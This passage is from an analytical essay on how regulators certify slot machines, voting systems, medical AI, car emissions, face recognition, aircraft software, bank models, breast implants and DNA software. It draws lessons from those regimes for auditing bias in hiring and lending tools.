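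Nevada also requires some machines to monitor themselves. A game that involves skill has to calculate its actual payout every 10,000 games, because players may be better or worse than the designers expected. If the result differs from the theoretical payout by more than four percentage points three times in a row, the machine stops.

The manufacturer chooses its laboratory and negotiates the fee, which gives the laboratory a reason to please its client. Nevada tries to limit this by barring laboratories from holding a financial interest in any manufacturer or helping to design a product, and by requiring them to report attempts to influence them. State inspectors can enter a laboratory at any time. The state can also take up to two copies of a new machine and dismantle them itself, at the manufacturer's expense.

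Insiders can get around these checks. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, who worked for the Nevada regulator, tampered with the laptop program his colleagues used to inspect slot machines. When an inspector connected a laptop to a machine, the program installed code that paid a jackpot after a particular sequence of bets, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*. The state traced at least $42,000 in false jackpots. Harris was caught only after he began predicting keno results and an accomplice won a $100,000 payout in Atlantic City.

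Eddie Tipton was the security director of an association of US state lotteries. The ABA Journal reported that, according to investigators, someone had added code to a lottery's random-number generator after a security firm audited it. On three days a year, the code switched to a method whose results Tipton could predict. A randomness test on a randomly chosen day would have had less than a 1% chance of falling on one of those days. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a sentence of up to 25 years, according to The Gazette (2017). Comparing the software's hash with that of the audited version before every draw would probably have exposed the change, if someone other than Tipton had done the check.

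### Voting machines

Congress created the Election Assistance Commission in 2002, after the disputed 2000 presidential election. The commission adopts the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) with technical help from NIST, which also assesses testing laboratories before the commission accredits them. Forty-one states require some part of the federal testing and certification process, according to the commission's *Overview of Voting Systems Testing and Certification in the United States* (2025). Some require full federal certification, while others require only testing by an accredited laboratory.

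Under standards written in 2002, a voting machine may misread at most one in 500,000 ballot positions, the places where a voter could make a mark, during testing. For a laboratory to be 95% confident that a machine meets this limit, the machine must read about 1.5 million positions (25,000 ballots with 60 positions each) without an error. The test is practical because the laboratory can prepare the ballots itself and knows how the machine should read each one.

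Most of the other requirements concern features such as security, privacy and access for disabled voters. One laboratory, SLI Compliance, counts about 1,200 requirements, which can lead to 6,000 to 8,000 individual tests. Manufacturers typically pay around $1 million for the tests, according to the commission's report *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026). SLI Compliance's *Voting Systems Certification Program* (2021) shows that the laboratory is a trading name of Gaming Laboratories International, so the same company tests slot machines and voting machines.

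After the tests, the manufacturer compiles the software under controlled conditions. The commission keeps this "trusted build" and its hash so that election officials can check their machines against it.

The process is slow. The commission adopted version 2.0 of the guidelines in February 2021 but did not certify the first system under it until July 2025, and by May 2026 it had certified only two. Manufacturers entirely ignored version 1.1, which was adopted in 2015. After the commission certifies a system, states run their own checks. Hart InterCivic, which makes the first version 2.0 system, says Texas was only the sixth state to approve it. Another vendor, ES&S, says in its *VVSG FAQ* that its machines now in use are certified to version 1.0, which dates from 2005. ES&S submitted its second system for version 2.0 in October 2026.

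Small changes can go through a shorter procedure. In July 2025, for instance, the Election Assistance Commission let a vendor add a new Dell computer to its system because the old model was no longer on sale. The commission also treats some security patches as minor changes. But replacing the operating system on the computers that total the votes has meant recertifying the entire voting system, according to *Plain Talk Series on Understanding Voting System Updates Part 6* from TrustTheVote, a project that develops open election technology. This requirement can leave voters with a less secure system. Before the 2020 election, Ginny Badanes of Microsoft complained that officials had to choose between known vulnerabilities and an uncertified system, according to Channel Futures' *State of U.S. Election Security*.

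The commission nonetheless tells the public in *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025) that all the systems it has certified are secure, including those certified under older guidelines, and that no system will lose its certificate because the guidelines have changed. Calling them all secure goes too far, because a certificate is good evidence that a machine met a particular list of requirements, but attackers aren't limited to that list. In 2007 California asked university researchers to attack approved systems from three vendors, and they found serious weaknesses in all three. In 2022 the federal cybersecurity agency published nine vulnerabilities in a certified touchscreen machine used in Georgia and elsewhere, though it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them. The commission has since added penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.

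Elections have a safeguard that doesn't depend on certification. Where voters mark paper ballots, officials can count a random sample by hand and compare it with the machine's totals, which can reveal a wrong result whatever caused it.

### Medical software and the IDx-DR trial

Medical software has three main routes to the US market. Under the most common, called 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of product with low or moderate risk. Products with the highest risk need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. Manufacturers pay for their own studies and also pay the FDA a fee. In fiscal 2025 the standard fees were $24,335 for a 510(k), $162,235 for De Novo and $540,783 for premarket approval.

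IDx-DR took the De Novo route. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, and tells staff at a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient to a specialist. No doctor has to interpret the images. Its maker ran a trial at ten primary care sites in the United States, with two main thresholds fixed in advance. The software had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it (its specificity).

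Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the results in 2018. An independent reading centre used more detailed images to decide which patients had the disease. It reached a diagnosis for 852 patients, and the software could read the images of 819 of them (96.1%).

| | Threshold | Patients classified correctly | Adjusted result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
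| Specificity | 82.5% | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The researchers adjusted the results because they had recruited extra patients who were likely to have the disease. Both results exceeded their thresholds, and the FDA allowed the software onto the market in April 2018. The true sensitivity could still be below the 85% threshold, because the interval extends below that figure. The software would have failed if the whole interval had needed to exceed the threshold, as under the tolerance band described earlier.

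The trial was also too small to give precise results for individual groups. Just over a quarter of the participants were black. If the disease was as common among them as among the others, about 57 black participants had it. If the software had detected 50 of those cases, its sensitivity for black patients could plausibly have been anywhere from 77% to 94%.

Still, this is a much better way to set a pass mark than most hiring vendors use. The company couldn't choose a threshold that flattered its software after seeing the results, and it tested the software on new patients in the kind of clinic that would use it. Although Abràmoff founded the company, the diagnoses came from outside it.

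Later products have had an easier path. Once the FDA authorised IDx-DR, competitors could use the 510(k) route and compare their software with it. The FDA often accepts tests on stored images, and many public summaries describe no study on patients.

### Approving changes in advance

Normally a manufacturer must apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This suits software that changes once every few years, but not a model whose developer wants to retrain it every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

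The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, asks for three things in a plan:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The methods for developing and testing each change, including the data and the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes could affect one another.

Suppose the maker of an eye-disease detector wants to support a second camera. Its plan could require the new version to reach 85% sensitivity with that camera on 500 new patients, without getting worse on the original one. If the new version reaches only 83%, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't use the plan to add glaucoma detection.

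This is more flexible than Nevada's approval of each change and much safer than letting the developer decide. But it relies on the developer to run the tests honestly and stay within the plan. It also requires fresh test data, because a developer that reuses the same patients' data for every update will gradually tune its software to those patients.

### Missing results by race and sex

The FDA encourages manufacturers to test on patients who resemble the people the device will serve, but published information about these tests is limited. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 692 AI devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people tested, so no more than 3.6% could have compared results between races.

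Reporting by sex was somewhat better. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), Daniel Windecker and colleagues found clinical studies for 505 of 903 devices, and sex-specific data for 145 of those. FDA reviewers may have seen more data in the confidential files, which a hospital choosing between products usually can't see.

Pulse oximeters show that a device can meet a numerical standard and still work worse for one group. An oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment absorbs some of that light. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which most doctors would find reassuring, with laboratory tests of arterial blood taken within ten minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the true level was below 88%, which is dangerously low, for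 11.7% of these readings among black patients and 3.6% among white patients. In a second set of data, from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

Researchers had reported a similar problem as early as 1990. Under guidance from 2013, the FDA recommended testing an oximeter on at least ten healthy people, including at least two with dark skin (or 15% of the group, if that was more). For ordinary finger sensors, the typical error across all the readings had to be no more than 3 percentage points, calculated as

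$$A_{\text{rms}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{reading}_i-\text{true level}_i)^2}.$$

Suppose the typical error is 2 points for eight light-skinned volunteers and 5 points for two dark-skinned volunteers, with the same number of readings from each person. The combined error is $\sqrt{0.8\times 4+0.2\times 25}$, or about 2.9 points, so the device passes. It would fail badly if tested only on the dark-skinned volunteers. Pooling hides the difference here, as it did when pymetrics combined applicants for different jobs.

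In January 2025 the FDA proposed that manufacturers test pulse oximeters on at least 150 people, with at least a quarter of them in each of three ranges of skin tone. Manufacturers would also have to check whether the error changes with skin tone. These changes address the older guidance's small sample and its reliance on a single average error. Researchers had first described the problem more than 30 years earlier.

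### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Until 2017, regulators in the United States and Europe approved ordinary cars almost entirely on the basis of laboratory tests. A technician drove the car on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds, while instruments measured the exhaust. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the procedure, manufacturers do most of the testing, and the agency repeats some of it in its own laboratory. In Europe, a manufacturer can choose among national authorities and testing bodies, which compete for its business.

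A fixed schedule makes results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise. Software in Volkswagen's diesels monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, the car turned its pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, rose far above the limit. In the US, manufacturers have to disclose software that weakens pollution controls, but Volkswagen had not done so.

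The discovery began with a small study funded by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group that wanted to show European regulators that diesels could be clean under strict American rules. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment in the boot. In their 2014 report, the engineers found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory.

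Hills, traffic and weather all affect emissions measured on the road, so a car that exceeded the limit by 20% might only have been driven in difficult conditions. Those conditions could not explain emissions 15 times the limit. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the EPA refused to approve its diesel cars for the next model year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

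That September the EPA also told manufacturers that it might test cars under any conditions likely in normal driving, without announcing them beforehand. From September 2017 the EU required new models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. In the road test, the car is driven for 90 to 120 minutes in towns, in the countryside and on motorways while portable instruments on board measure its emissions.

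The first road limit allowed new diesels to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 mg per kilometre instead of 80. The EU justified this partly by the inaccuracy of portable instruments. It cut the allowance to 1.1 times for new models from 2023. Manufacturers can still tune a car to the edges of the permitted temperatures and driving styles, but they have to make the pollution controls work over a far wider range of conditions, which is harder than programming the car to recognise one test schedule.

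The EU also strengthened checks after approval. Since September 2020, member states have had to test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. These powers matter more than the portable instruments, which already existed when Volkswagen was cheating.

### NIST's public tests of face recognition

NIST tests products without certifying them. Developers send it their face-recognition software in compiled form, so NIST can run the program but not read the code. It tests each program on millions of government photographs, such as mugshots and visa pictures, that the developers don't have, and publishes the results under the developer's name. Taking part is free and voluntary, and there is no pass mark.

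In December 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published a report on demographic differences in the accuracy of face recognition software. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. The rate of false positives, where the software matches photographs of two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In visa photographs it was highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. The rate of false negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, usually differed by less than a factor of three.

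Suppose a program, at its set threshold, produces one false positive per 100,000 comparisons for one group and one per 1,000 for another. If the police compare a suspect's photograph with those of 10,000 innocent people from each group, they should expect 0.1 false matches in the first group and ten in the second. An overall accuracy figure of 99.9% would not show this difference.

NIST also found that several algorithms developed in China did not have the usual high false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that more varied training data could help. Some of the most accurate programs for searching large databases had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. The results let buyers identify these programs and developers see where their competitors did better.

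The scheme has gaps. A company can decline to take part, and the program it submits may not be the one it sells. A company can also gradually learn what does well on NIST's photographs by submitting improved versions. Clear photographs from a visa office are easier to match than blurry video from a shop, so results on one may not hold for the other. And since no program can fail, a police force can buy one that performs very differently across groups and set whatever threshold it likes.

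### Using these methods for hiring and lending

Everyone involved agrees on how a voting machine should read a properly marked ballot, and specialists can check a software diagnosis by examining the eye. Hiring tools have no agreed standard to be tested against, because managers disagree about what makes a good billing clerk. Credit models fall in between, because a lender learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. A regulator could therefore set accuracy limits for credit models more easily than for hiring tools, as long as it accounted for the unknown outcomes for rejected applicants.

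A slot machine also has the same odds in Reno as in Las Vegas, but the résumé tool's impact ratio varies from one employer to the next, so a laboratory could certify only properties of the tool itself. It could check that the same résumé always gets the same score, that changing the name on a résumé doesn't change its score, and that sex and race aren't inputs.

Hashes would be easy to use here too, at least for tools that stay fixed between updates. The hospital group could use one to confirm that it was running the same version 3 that the laboratory tested. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the group would need the right to inspect them or the kind of cryptographic proof described earlier.

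A public body could also copy NIST and keep a secret collection of résumés from volunteers who had stated their sex, race and age. It would run every vendor's tool on them and publish selection rates by group at several cut-offs. Buyers could then compare products, which they can hardly do from New York's audits, though the results would not predict any one employer's figures. The body would need to replace the résumés regularly, because job titles and writing styles change and vendors would learn from repeated attempts.

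Requiring approval of every change, as Nevada does, would work poorly for a model that its developer retrains every month. The vendor would probably put off useful repairs, as voting-machine makers did. A change plan would work better. It might let the vendor retrain the résumé tool on newer records of the same kind if the new version had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on 2,000 applicants whose records were not used to train it, and if its precision did not fall by more than two points for either men or women. If the new version missed either limit, customers would stay on the old one. Adding video interviews would require a new application.

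Data from real hiring is the equivalent of a road test. Employers could report selection rates by job to the regulator, which would compare them with the vendor's certified results. If a tool had a ratio of 0.9 in the laboratory and 0.6 across 40 employers, the regulator should investigate but not assume fraud, because the employers might have attracted different applicants or used a stricter cut-off. Volkswagen's engineers had no innocent explanation for emissions 15 times the limit, but a hiring vendor will often have one for a lower ratio. The regulator will need the applicants' records to check it.

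## Certification by reviewing the maker: aircraft software, bank models, implants and DNA software

A laboratory can show that a voting machine rarely misreads ballots by feeding it enough marked ones, but it can't run an airliner's flight software for long enough to show that it is safe. Regulators want failures that could destroy an aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and showing this with 95% confidence would take one aircraft more than 300,000 years of faultless flying. Other products are hard to test for other reasons. A tester has to cut open a breast implant to analyse its filling, a bank has to wait years to learn which borrowers repay, and DNA from crime scenes comes in too many combinations to test them all.

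The people who oversee these products therefore rely heavily on reviewing the maker's or user's methods, records and tests. Most bias standards also rely on such reviews, so their drafters can learn from what the reviews of these products have missed.

### How DO-178C sets the evidence for aircraft software

Makers of aircraft software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts as a way of meeting its rules. Engineers first work out what would happen to the whole aircraft if a function failed. The severity of the result determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the maker has to meet.

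| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Each condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Each decision, with every outcome |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 | Each statement |
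| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set coverage |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set coverage |

One objective is to link every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that checks it. An independent check must come from someone other than the person who did the work, but the checker can work at the same company.

Suppose a line of code opens a valve if the pressure is high and the pump is running. At Level C, one test in which the valve opens is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the valve stays shut. Level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one in which only the pressure is too low, and one in which only the pump is off.

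DO-178C concentrates effort where a fault could kill people, but compliance mainly shows that the software does what its requirements specify. A maker can meet every objective and still deliver a dangerous aircraft if the requirements are dangerous or the software is assigned too low a level.

### Boeing's own reviewers and the 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to review every design, so it delegates much of the work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, a manufacturer's employees review their own company's designs on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft better than outsiders would, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, and a little over 40 FAA staff oversaw them.

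The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It took its readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the airflow. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

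The software did what Boeing had designed it to do, and the main error was in the safety assessment. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, more than four times as far as before. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within four seconds and have plenty of time to recover. This assumption let Boeing give MCAS a less critical safety rating and avoid a more complex assessment, according to a government timeline reported by Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing didn't point out the changes to the FAA's certification engineers, and the FAA soon approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manuals.

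Boeing already had evidence against the four-second assumption. House investigators found that in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance held that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, so with a catastrophic rating, Boeing would have struggled to justify relying on one sensor.

Delegation's share of the blame is harder to determine. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the House report's five main factors, along with production pressure and a culture of concealment. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

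However, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, a non-partisan watchdog, reached similar conclusions in a 2021 audit. It found that the FAA hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the ODA structure did not make Boeing's reviewers independent enough. More FAA engineers would have helped little if nobody told them about the stronger version of MCAS. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA were well placed to tell them, but in a 2016 company survey cited by the House investigators, 39% of these employees reported possible undue pressure.

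The Inspector General also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. House investigators took this as evidence that the process was flawed, since a "compliant airplane" had crashed twice in less than five months.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information, gave the FAA a say in who may represent it, and banned companies from pressuring those representatives. The same month, staff of the Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was recertifying the MAX. The Inspector General's website still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule for changed products to cover new technology in old designs.

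### Validation inside banks

US banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold, and to estimate how risky their trades are. The main rules for checking these models came from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

The regulators' central idea was "effective challenge": people who had neither built the model nor stood to gain from its approval should examine it critically. These validators needed incentives to find faults, the technical skill to do so, and enough influence to get them fixed. If a model had severe faults, the bank was supposed to reject it. Validation had three parts:

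1. Validators judged whether the model's design, data and assumptions made sense for its purpose.
2. They monitored the model in use. If staff often overrode its results, for example, it probably needed revision.
3. They compared its predictions with what happened, using a period that the developers hadn't used to build it.

Banks were to review each model at least once a year. Government examiners then assessed each bank's validation and could tell the bank to correct weaknesses, which gave internal validators some support against impatient managers.

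Internal review of bank models did not always work. Validators who work for the bank can give way to pressure, even when their formal duties are properly defined. In January 2012 JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new model for measuring trading risk while the unit that wanted it was pressing for a quick decision. The model ran partly on spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. The unit's trades went on to lose about $6 billion, and JPMorgan described the modelling errors in its own report a year later.

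On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and keeps the idea of effective challenge. But it drops the yearly review and accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete. It also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

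The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, although the regulators say banks should still decide on suitable controls for them. A bank that used a language model to read loan applications would therefore have less guidance on checking it than on checking a traditional credit score. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

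### Why good bank models can fail on fair lending

Neither version of the guidance sets a test for differences between groups. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 5% of approved borrowers will default, and 5.1% do. A validator would judge the model accurate. If the bank approved 80% of white applicants and 56% of black applicants, the impact ratio would be 0.7, but the validator could meet the guidance without calculating it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same problem in health care, where a tool predicted costs accurately but underestimated how ill black patients were.

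The 2011 definition of model risk covered "adverse consequences", including damage to the bank's reputation, but the 2026 definition covers only adverse financial consequences. When a bank wrongly rejects a creditworthy applicant, the applicant bears most of the harm. The bank loses some profit, but that loss never appears in its records of defaults.

Good validation still helps with fair lending, because an examiner who suspects discrimination can use the bank's list of models, its documents and its record of overrides. But somebody has to look for the discrimination, and until recently that was a separate job under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, says that Regulation B, which implements the act, had contained an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977.

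The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test five days after the new model guidance appeared. Its *12 CFR Part 1002* notice says that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims by August. The OCC had also rescinded its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, including the guidance's appendix on compliance.

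The National Urban League and an association of community development organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October to challenge the rule, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted such claims in 2015. But banks now have much less reason to test their credit card and car loan models for adverse impact, or to look for less discriminatory models that predict default equally well.

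### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants worldwide. European regulators did not approve implants themselves. Under the EU directive then in force, PIP could hire a notified body to examine its design file, approve its quality system and make periodic inspections. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. The design file specified medical silicone from an approved supplier, but PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

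TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff used the notice to hide the industrial silicone. TÜV did not examine PIP's business records or order tests of the implants. In March 2010, after doctors had reported an unusual number of ruptures, inspectors from the French regulator discovered the fraud. At least 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A British government review found that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands.

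A chemical test of a few finished implants could have exposed the fraud, as could a check of PIP's accounts. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000 because PIP was already bankrupt. She argued that the invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

German judges asked the EU's Court of Justice what TÜV had been required to check. Under the directive, a notified body "may" make unannounced visits and order tests, so the Court held in 2017 that they had no general duty to visit unannounced, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The Court left the conditions for compensation to national law.

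Schmitt lost her case, but later claimants did better. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in another PIP case that a notified body can owe patients compensation if it breaches its duties. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent. TÜV has maintained that PIP deceived it and that it did what the law required. Its claim to have followed the law has some merit for the years before anyone had reason to suspect PIP, which shows how weak the legal requirements were.

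The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, makes several of these options mandatory. A notified body must inspect a manufacturer at least once a year. At least once every five years, it must also inspect without notice and test a sample of products during that visit. For the highest-risk devices, including breast implants, it must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the amounts the manufacturer bought or made match the number of finished devices. A lead auditor generally can't inspect the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

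These measures are practical responses to the PIP fraud, especially the comparison of purchases with output. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, and one surprise visit in five years leaves a lot of time to cheat. Notified bodies will also assess some systems under the EU AI Act, so it matters whether they test the product or mainly read its documentation.

### DNA software that complies with its standard

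Crime-scene DNA is often a mixture from several people. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to estimate whether a suspect contributed to it. The result is a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{DNA results}\mid\text{the suspect contributed})}{P(\text{DNA results}\mid\text{an unknown person contributed instead})}$$

A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if the suspect did not. The ratio also depends on the analyst, who has to enter how many people's DNA is in the mixture.

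Each laboratory must validate the DNA software before using it in criminal cases, partly to find its limits, such as the number of contributors to a sample beyond which it becomes unreliable. In 2020 the Standards Board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these studies. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five validation reports from four US laboratories on STRmix, a program whose developers say it has been used in more than 690,000 cases. All five reports could count as compliant with ASB 018, but none used the failures found in testing to limit the kinds of sample the laboratory would analyse.

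Several of the reports contain evidence of serious errors. At New York City's laboratory, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, which sometimes made the program exclude a true contributor. According to the report, a trained analyst would notice and correct odd results from a related problem, but the laboratory hadn't tested whether analysts do. Two other laboratories told the program the true number of contributors, which analysts never know in real cases.

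The laboratories rarely stated in advance what would count as a failure. Maryland's state police found that the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of non-contributors and missed up to 16% of true contributors, and concluded that it performed "as expected". New York's first report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". Colorado's report advised analysts to "exhibit caution" with certain samples, advice that doesn't specify when to stop using the program.

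Sample sizes also varied widely. New York's second study tested 169 two-person and 40 five-person mixtures, while Maryland's tested 30 and 17. A program that made no errors on 17 mixtures could still fail on up to 16% of similar ones. Maryland used a single four-person sample to test whether repeated runs gave consistent results.

Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of the standard. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, but not to measure how often the analyst and the program together get the answer wrong. Laboratories must test samples that represent their intended casework, but don't have to state what that casework is. The standard also doesn't prohibit the developer from doing the laboratory's validation, and the developer's copyright notice appears on two of the reports.

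The study can't show how common poor validation is, because about 100 US reports probably exist and the researchers could find only five in the public repository. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland's is presented as complying with it. The researchers deliberately read the requirements in the most permissive way, and an accreditation body might be stricter. Two of the researchers regularly testify as experts in cases that involve such software. The study also can't show that STRmix is unreliable, but it does show that compliance with ASB 018 is weak evidence of reliability. This matters because at least one federal court has counted compliance in favour of admitting the results.

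Other judges have looked more closely. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated, which judges can do only if the laboratory has stated a range.

### Who answers for a failure

| | Who reviews the work | What authorities can do | How faults come to light | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
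| Aircraft software | The manufacturer's employees on the FAA's behalf, and FAA staff | Refuse certificates, ground aircraft, impose fines | Manufacturers must report certain failures, and public investigators study crashes | Mainly the manufacturer; US law largely protects the FAA from claims over certification |
| Bank models | The bank's validators, whose work examiners review | Act on illegal or unsafe practices, but no longer on breaches of the guidance alone | Mostly through the bank's monitoring and confidential examinations | The bank for bad loans; rejected applicants for unfair refusals, unless they win in court |
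| Implants | A notified body that the manufacturer pays | Withdraw products and certificates, prosecute the manufacturer | Manufacturers must report serious incidents | The manufacturer, and in some countries the notified body; otherwise patients |
| DNA software | The laboratory, sometimes with the developer's help | Exclude the results from a trial | Mostly through laboratories' own disclosures and challenges in court | Mainly the defendant |

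Makers have sometimes faced severe penalties, but only after the harm was done. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison. Reviewers have usually risked much less. Making them liable gives them a reason to look harder, though it will also raise their fees and may lead them to refuse risky clients. A reasonable compromise is to make reviewers liable when they ignore warning signs or skip a required check, but not whenever a maker deceives them.

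### Lessons for process standards on bias

A bias standard could copy DO-178C and require more evidence where a wrong decision does more damage. Monthly monitoring might be enough if recruiters used the résumé tool only to decide whom to phone first, but an outsider should test it before use if it rejected people automatically. The 737 MAX shows that someone other than the maker should check the maker's rating of the possible damage, and check it again when the tool gains more influence. The EU AI Act has a similar weakness, because a provider can sometimes declare that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk.

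Software companies could follow banking's example and give validators the authority to stop a release. But validators test a model against the objectives they are given, and they could do this well without ever calculating a selection rate, so the standard has to include fairness as an objective.

The check on PIP's purchases has a direct equivalent in hiring. An auditor can compare the number of applications in the employer's recruitment system with the number of records in the bias test. If 1,000 people applied and the test covers 950, the company has to account for the other 50. The comparison takes little time and would catch a vendor that had left out 50 rejected women to raise its impact ratio. Unannounced repeat tests, which helped make pollution audits in Gujarat more honest, would also be useful here.

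ASB 018 shows the risk of vague wording in a standard. A company told to "address bias" or "consider affected groups" can comply by writing a few paragraphs. A stronger standard would require it to state the largest acceptable gap before testing, test the tool with recruiters who use it as they normally would, and list the jobs and groups for which the evidence is too weak. The European draft standard prEN 18283 already requires tolerances to be set in advance, but it only recommends testing real-world outcomes.

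A process standard is less reliable for bias than for these other risks. Investigators know when an aircraft has crashed, and a surgeon can see that an implant has ruptured, but rejected applicants usually can't tell whether the tool treated them unfairly, so far fewer complaints will reach a regulator. People also agree that a crash is a failure, but they disagree about which gaps between groups count as one.

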